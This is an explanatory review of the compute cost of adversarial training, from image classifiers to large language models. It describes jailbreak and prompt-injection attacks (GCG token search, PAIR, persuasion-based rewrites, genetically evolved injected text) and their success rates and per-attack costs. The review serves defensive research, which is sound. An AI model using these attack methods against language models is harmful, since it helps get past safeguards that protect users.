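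| Method | CIFAR-10 time | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet time | Tiny-ImageNet AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, weight averaging | 7,027 s | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 28,573 s | 19.8 ± 0.2% |
| LIET | 2,605 s | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 11,463 s | 19.9 ± 0.1% |
| GradAlign | 5,612 s | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 35,944 s | 17.9 ± 0.2% |
| N-FGSM | 1,941 s | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 8,163 s | 18.8 ± 0.1% |
| Free training | 1,979 s | 44.3 ± 0.2% | 8,293 s | 13.5 ± 0.1% |
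| FGSM, random start | 1,902 s | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 8,129 s | 16.3 ± 0.7% |
| FGSM, zero start | 1,996 s | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 8,109 s | 14.9 ± 3.8% |

LIET, a single-step method from 2025 that removes label information during training, comes within half a point of PGD's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 37% of PGD's training time. N-FGSM is almost five points more accurate under attack than the original random-start method and takes 2% longer. GradAlign is hard to justify, since it is no more robust than N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 and takes nearly three times as long. On Tiny-ImageNet it is slower than PGD and less robust than N-FGSM.

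The ranking on Tiny-ImageNet is fairly similar, with LIET and PGD again almost tied, except that free training falls to last among these seven. Other methods in the benchmark change rank more. NuAT, which penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and attacked images, had the best score of any single-step method on CIFAR-10 (50.1%) and the worst on Tiny-ImageNet (10.2%).

Many collapses don't show up in these scores because the benchmark keeps each run's checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, so a run can fail halfway and still score well. When Pan retrained zero-start FGSM under the same protocol, it collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with all three random seeds. Its CIFAR-10 scores in the benchmark are low but look stable, with a spread of only 0.3 points. Pan counted 11 collapsed runs in the benchmark's published CIFAR-10 training curves, and in seven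 of them the averaged weights never collapsed.

Checkpoint selection can also miss a failure. ELLE, a method that encourages a locally linear loss, averaged 50.7% accuracy under PGD-10 but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points. The AutoAttack figures are consistent with two successful runs at about 47% and one failed run at about 3%.

Averaged weights also provide a cheap way to rescue a run. Pan resets the model to its running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops too far, which takes no extra gradient passes. This does not save zero-start FGSM training, because its average eventually drifts as well. Pan therefore combines the reset with a stronger single-step method that needs three forward passes per update. That method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without resets and in none of four with them. It reached 50.45% under AutoAttack, level with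 PGD, and on CIFAR-100 it slightly beat PGD at roughly half the cost. (Pan is also an author of the benchmark and of LIET.)

The benchmark has no row for standard training, so we can compare the methods' times with one another but can't measure their overhead relative to standard training directly. If an FGSM epoch takes twice as long as a standard one, a standard CIFAR-10 run would take about 1,000 seconds. PGD would then take about seven times as long as standard training, LIET about 2.6 times as long and N-FGSM about twice as long.

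## What adversarial training costs for large language models

An attack on an image can follow the gradient in small steps because a pixel can take almost any value. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so it can't be changed in small steps. An attacker can use the gradient to pick promising replacement tokens, but has to try them to find out whether they work. Discrete attacks, which search over actual text, therefore spend most of their compute scoring candidates, and the k+1 rule no longer gives their compute overhead.

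Attackers also have a different goal, which is to find a wording that gets a chat model to answer harmful requests developers trained it to refuse. Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wants.

### Discrete and continuous attacks

The best-known discrete attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens to the request and improves it one token at a time. Each step uses one backward pass to list promising replacements, runs a forward pass on each of 512 of them, and keeps the best. A full attack takes hundreds of thousands of forward passes.

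In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues built R2D2 around this attack. It was the first adversarial training method that made a language model clearly more robust. To save compute, R2D2 keeps its attack strings from earlier in training and improves them by only five GCG steps at each update. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) count 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for each attacked example. An update on that example therefore takes about 860 times as many FLOPs as a standard one.

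A continuous attack changes a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, instead of the tokens themselves. Because the attack can change these numbers by any amount, projected gradient descent works as it does on images, and ten steps take ten forward and ten backward passes. The altered embeddings usually don't match any real tokens, so a user usually couldn't type the attack. Training against it is therefore useful only if the resulting robustness carries over to attacks made of text.

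Xhonneux and colleagues tested two versions. CAT trains on ordinary conversations and harmful requests altered by an attack. CAPO uses a different loss and needs no ordinary conversations.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward / backward passes per attack | 2,565 / 5 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Attacked examples per batch | 32 of 256 | 8 of 64 | 64 of 64 |
| Updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
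| Total passes | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Time per update | 1,567.8 s | 3.2 s | 3.2 s |

Xhonneux and colleagues report that their training needs 299 times less compute than R2D2. That is the ratio of R2D2's total to CAPO's, and it combines 54 times fewer passes per update with 5.6 times fewer updates. Against CAT the ratio is about 708. CAT's total looks too low at first, since 20 passes for each of 64 examples over 780 updates would come to about a million. The difference arises because CAT attacks only an eighth of each batch. (The calculation also counts 54 ordinary examples per batch where there should be 56, which changes the total by about 1%.)

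These ratios compare one kind of adversarial training with another. Xhonneux and colleagues say that ten continuous steps still lengthen training by an order of magnitude relative to fine-tuning without an attack, but their own pass counts give a smaller overhead. CAPO takes six times as many passes as the same training without attacks, because each example needs ten pairs of passes for the attack and two for the update (one for the safe response and one for the harmful one). CAT takes 2.1 times as many, since most of its examples are ordinary conversations.

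Training with a single attack step, as in the fast training of image models, cut GCG's success rate against Gemma, a model with 2 billion weights, from 70% to 7.5%. Ten-step training cut it to 17.5%. The difference is four of the 40 test prompts, so one step may be no better than ten, but it doesn't look worse. GCG was the only attack tested. The one-step model lost slightly more accuracy than the ten-step model on general-knowledge and science questions.

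### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations of an intermediate layer, so the attack's backward pass can stop there instead of continuing to the input. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) compared it with the other methods. The researchers turned Llama-3.1-8B into a classifier that predicts whether a film review is positive, and attacked it by adding ten tokens to the review.

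Their FLOP counts are for one training example of 512 tokens. Plain fine-tuning on that example takes 23 trillion FLOPs, at the usual 6 FLOPs per weight per token and the 7.5 billion weights they count. The multiples below are their counts divided by that figure.

| Training | Trillion FLOPs per example | Multiple of plain fine-tuning | GCG success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 97% |
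| R2D2 | 3,750 | 163 | 58% |
| Continuous | 185 | 8.0 | 8% |
| Latent | 167 | 7.2 | 2% |
| Latent, attack computed on a pruned model | 140 | 6.1 | 15% |

The multiple for R2D2 depends heavily on the settings. This version generates its attacks in rounds and reuses them, so training on more examples per round lowers the compute per example. The same calculation gives multiples of 35 and 40 for two smaller models. Llama's multiple was higher partly because He and colleagues halved its batch size, so the compute for each search was divided among half as many examples.

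The gap between continuous and latent training also depends on the number of attack steps, which was eight in the latent runs and ten in the continuous runs. With eight steps, continuous training would take about 154 trillion FLOPs, slightly less than latent training. But when He and colleagues timed both methods with eight steps on a model with 1.4 billion weights, latent training was faster, taking 0.65 seconds per step compared with 0.79 for continuous training.

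The multiple also depends on the baseline. Their continuous runs trained only a small adapter (extra weights added to a frozen model). Standard adapter training takes about 4 FLOPs per weight per token instead of 6, so the multiple against that baseline is 12. This is one more than k+1 because each update also trains on the clean example.

### Does the cheaper training give the same robustness?

On film reviews, the methods that used less compute were more robust than R2D2, though He and colleagues note that R2D2 might improve with more rounds. R2D2 was more robust on a task in which a 1.4-billion-weight model had to check whether two passwords matched. GCG succeeded 4% of the time after R2D2 and 88% of the time after latent training, compared with 92% without any defence. The inputs were only 12 to 20 tokens long, so ten extra tokens changed them far more than they changed a review. Latent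 training may not prepare a model for changes that large.

Xhonneux and colleagues argue that robustness to continuous attacks carries over to text attacks. Across models trained with different settings, the loss under a continuous attack had a 0.99 correlation with the loss under GCG. However, the p-value they report corresponds to only four data points.

Results also vary between laboratories. In their tests, PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded on 60% of prompts against R2D2 and 10% against continuous training. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, tested published models trained with the same two methods and found the reverse ranking, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for continuous training. They therefore also report the share of prompts on which at least one of their attacks succeeded, which is closer to what a determined attacker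 could achieve.

Their own method, MixAT, combines both kinds of attack. A language model first rewrites the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion techniques. This rewriting costs less than a dollar per training run. MixAT then adds a continuous perturbation to the rewritten text. Half of the training batches use the rewritten requests, and the rest use the original ones. The table gives their results for Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion weights. The last column shows the share of 250 harmless requests that the model still answered. Before any adversarial training, it answered 98.8% of them.

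| Training | Updates | GPU-hours | Estimated cost | Prompts broken by at least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 2,000 | 128 (A100) | $192 | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Continuous | 760 | 13.3 (A100) | $20 | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Latent, two variants | 100 | 1.7 (H200) | $8 | 52.5% and 97.5% | 38.4% and 93.2% |
| Rewritten requests only | 300 | 5.7 (A100) | $9 | 77.5% | 94.0% |
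| MixAT | 300 | 8.0 (A100) or 2.1 (H200) | $11 | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 300 | 16.0 (H200) | $80 | 7.5% | 56.4% |

The published continuous model did about as badly as the retrained one in the table, with attacks succeeding on 70% of prompts. MixAT reduced this to 15% and cost less to train, mainly because it needed fewer updates, though each took about 1.5 times as long. Adding GCG attacks to a tenth of the training examples halved the rate to 7.5% but made training nearly eight times as expensive. The test used only 40 prompts, so the difference between 15% and 7.5% is three prompts. The larger gap between continuous training and MixAT also appeared on three other models, including one with 32 billion weights, where the rates were 82.5% for continuous training and 7.5% for MixAT.

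In most of these runs, the models became more robust but less useful. After MixAT training, attacks on Llama3-8B succeeded on 25% of prompts, but the model answered only 40% of the harmless requests, down from 98%.

R2D2 took about ten times as many GPU-hours as continuous adversarial training (CAT), a much smaller gap than the 708-fold difference in pass counts. The two runs used different code and hardware, and the R2D2 figure comes from its developers. Still, a tenfold saving may be closer to what a laboratory would see in practice, because the per-update times that Xhonneux and colleagues measured do not match the totals reported for full runs. Their 1,567.8 seconds per R2D2 update would put a full run at about 870 A100-hours, nearly seven times what its developers reported. Their 3.2 seconds per CAT update would put a full run at well under one GPU-hour, but Dékány and colleagues needed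 13.

Another way to save compute is to generate the attacks once, against the original model, instead of against the current weights. When Dékány and colleagues did this with MixAT, the share of breakable prompts roughly doubled, reaching 25% on Zephyr-7B and 52.5% on Llama3-8B. (They give MixAT's result on Zephyr-7B as 12.5% in some places and 15% in others.)

### Training against prompt injection

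Training on continuous attacks did not help in a recent attempt to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) added ten adjustable embeddings to the injected text, in one of three positions, and adjusted them for five or ten steps. Attacks succeeded against the six resulting models 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a baseline model trained on fixed text attacks. In the worst case, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 46.7% to 25.9%. However, the paper tested these six models only on fixed attacks, which the baseline already resisted. The results therefore don't show whether continuous training would help against attacks that adapt to the model, which broke the baseline about 90% of the time.

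Chen and colleagues instead trained on text attacks from PAIR, with 240 attempts for each of about 19,000 examples. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours, plus calls to commercial models that wrote and judged the attacks. They ruled out gradient-based text attacks as too slow, at about one GPU-minute per example, but that comes to roughly 320 GPU-hours for the whole dataset, about the same as their own run.

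An adaptive attack that evolves the injected text with a genetic algorithm succeeded 89.1% of the time against the baseline and 29.2% after adversarial training. Adding a new loss function, which takes almost no extra compute, lowered this to 12.3%. Reusing the saved attacks to train a 27-billion-weight model took 56 GPU-hours. On this model, adversarial training alone lowered the genetic attack's success rate only from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new loss brought it down to 13.3%. This suggests that reused attacks are less effective for training than fresh ones, but a second test suggests the opposite. Against an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, adversarial training alone cut the success rate from 94.0% to 6.5% on the larger model, but only from 95.1% to 23.5% on the smaller one.

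### Adversarial training as a share of pretraining

All the multiples so far are relative to fine-tuning, which uses far less compute than pretraining, the initial training on trillions of tokens. At the same rate per weight and token as fine-tuning, pretraining a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes

$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (1.5\times10^{13}) = 7.2\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

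At the rates He and colleagues give, adversarial training on 1,000 examples would add 0.00003% to pretraining compute with continuous attacks and 0.0005% with R2D2. Real runs use batches, and a thousand updates with 64 examples each would add 0.0016% and 0.033%, respectively. Adversarial training would have to cover about 20 billion tokens with continuous attacks, or 1 billion with R2D2, to reach 1% of pretraining compute.

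The run by Chen and colleagues, which took 288 GPU-hours on H200s, provides a check from actual hardware. An H200 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision normally used for training, so the run used at most about 10^21 FLOPs, not counting the commercial models. That is 0.14% of the pretraining compute in this example.

The low shares above depend on doing adversarial training late and on little data. If the model were attacked throughout pretraining, ten continuous steps on every example would multiply the total compute by about 7.7, to 5.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, and a single step would add two-thirds.

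These cost figures also come from academic recipes, and frontier developers may spend much more. Chen and colleagues say that the recipes companies use against prompt injection at production scale are proprietary, and that the companies have released only incomplete material about them. They also consider it almost infeasible for anyone outside those companies to use one expensive approach, which uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model alongside the defended one.

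### When attackers also spend more

How much compute a defender needs depends on how much attackers use. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured the compute used for attack and for defense as fractions of pretraining compute. They tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 12 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They mostly used classification tasks, such as spotting spam, because even the smallest models do these well. Each round of adversarial training used 1,000 examples.

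Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model on film reviews and less than 20% of the time against the largest, but on spam a model with 6.7 billion weights did worse than one with 124 million. During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute in total, because they use more compute on each example.

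Extra compute also helped attackers, even against adversarially trained models. In one comparison, Howe and colleagues adversarially trained each model with compute equal to 0.001% of that used for its pretraining. GCG's success rate rose smoothly as the number of attack steps increased to 128, though more slowly against larger models.

Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. When the defender doubled the compute for adversarial training, the attacker could keep that success rate with less than double the compute. If both doubled their compute, the attack therefore succeeded more often. This was true at every model size they studied, but the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. They suggest that sufficiently large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. This extrapolates beyond their data, which come mainly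 from classifiers facing attacks that add a short string of tokens.

Their comparison also doesn't reflect that a developer trains a model once, while an attacker has to search again for each new target unless an old attack still works. Chen and colleagues priced these searches for their 27-billion-weight model. A successful attack cost an average of $0.88 against the undefended model, $5.92 against the version trained on fixed attacks and $34.90 against their own version. The success rates were 81.3%, 78.8% and 8.8%, respectively.
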